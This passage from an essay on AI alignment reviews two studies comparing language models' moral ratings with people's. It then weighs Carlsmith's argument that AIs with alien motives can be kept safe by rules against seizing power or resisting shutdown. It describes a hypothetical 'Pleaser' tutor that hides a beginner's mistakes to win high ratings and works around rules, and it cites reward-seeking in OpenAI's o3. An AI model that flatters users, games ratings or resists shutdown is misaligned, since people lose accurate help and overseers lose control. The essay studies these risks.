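Two studies have looked for the predicted pattern in moral judgment, in which models match people on familiar questions but might differ on unfamiliar ones. Both measured the judgments models express, which are not the same as what they pursue.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. In one, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models to rate both. One model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

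| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, altered wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating was 2.6 for someone who campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 for someone who campaigned to free rightfully convicted ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

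Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting the argument's conclusion, but it probably doesn't show a difference in values. No plausible moral view treats shaving a man as nearly the worst thing to do to him, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.82. The model seems to have read the altered sentence as the familiar one. All four models are now old, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap by reading more accurately. A clearer test would ask a current model to explain what happened in each scenario, and count only the cases that it described correctly and still judged differently.

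In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found a subtler difference. People and five models read about a doctor who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much the average ratings rose on a six-point scale when the doctor reported the fraud. The figures for people come from a sample of 125.

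| Rater | Moral character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Both people and the models judged a doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud. But the models judged the decision kinder, while people judged it no kinder and somewhat more hostile. In four of the five models, perceived hostility was also less closely linked to the judgment of the doctor's character than it was in people.

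The models attributed these motives to a fictional doctor, so the study does not reveal the models' own motives or how they reached their ratings. It does show that agreement on a moral verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons for it. If the models' views of motive affect their verdicts, the models should be more lenient than people towards someone who reports a colleague out of spite, but Wu and Dreher did not test this.

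### Safe motives need not be human-like

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with even slightly wrong long-term goals could be catastrophic if it had enough power to pursue them without limit. But Carlsmith thinks that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such AIs can be safe even if their motives are rather strange.

In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI turns on its developers depends on how much it wants the power it could gain and on what weighs against seeking it. The AI may be content with its other options, afraid of failing, or averse to the actions involved. This aversion can work like a person's strict rule against lying, which forbids telling one lie now even to avoid telling five later. An AI could follow a similar rule against resisting shutdown without sharing human hopes for the distant future.

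A rule against calling a calculation correct when it contains a mistake would make Pleaser a safer tutor. But Pleaser would still seek high ratings, and it might praise a beginner's neat layout without mentioning the mistake. Carlsmith recognizes that a system may find the nearest strategy its rules do not forbid. People can guess how a flatterer will get around a rule because they know flatterers, but Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make such workarounds harder to foresee.

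Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use on new pictures. The comparison is reasonable for systems that do not search for gaps in their own rules, but it is less reassuring for very capable agents. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

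### Which premise carries the weight?

The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. Helper and Pleaser would diverge whether they ran on transistors or neurons, so the risk would remain even if models added exactly as people do. But the third premise shows only that several motives fit the training. To conclude that a model's values *probably* fail to match ours elsewhere, we also need to know which of those motives training tends to produce, and the usual version of the argument doesn't include this.

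Unfamiliar mechanisms might make it more likely that training produces a motive no person has. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that ChatGPT may be pursuing "a specific upbeat cadence" in users' replies. Training on human text, however, probably makes the model more likely to develop motives that characters in the text have. Reward-seeking that grows during reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's o3, is better evidence of a mismatch in values than any strange method of arithmetic, because it concerns what the model responds to when two authorities disagree.

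An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would train networks with different architectures on the same human text, then on the same examples of tutoring advanced students. They would train another set of networks with the same architecture on different text. They would then give every network beginners to teach and count how often it hid the mistake. If the rate varied mainly with the architecture, the mechanism would affect the motive, and the first premise would deserve more weight. If it varied mainly with the text, the training text would matter more than the mechanism.

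The researchers could also measure how much each network's method of addition differs from people's and check whether the networks with less human-like methods had more hidden mistakes. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor the critics discussed here report such a test. Small networks trained on brackets give some reason to expect a mixed result. Networks with the same design and training data followed different rules on new sequences, partly because of their random starting parameters.
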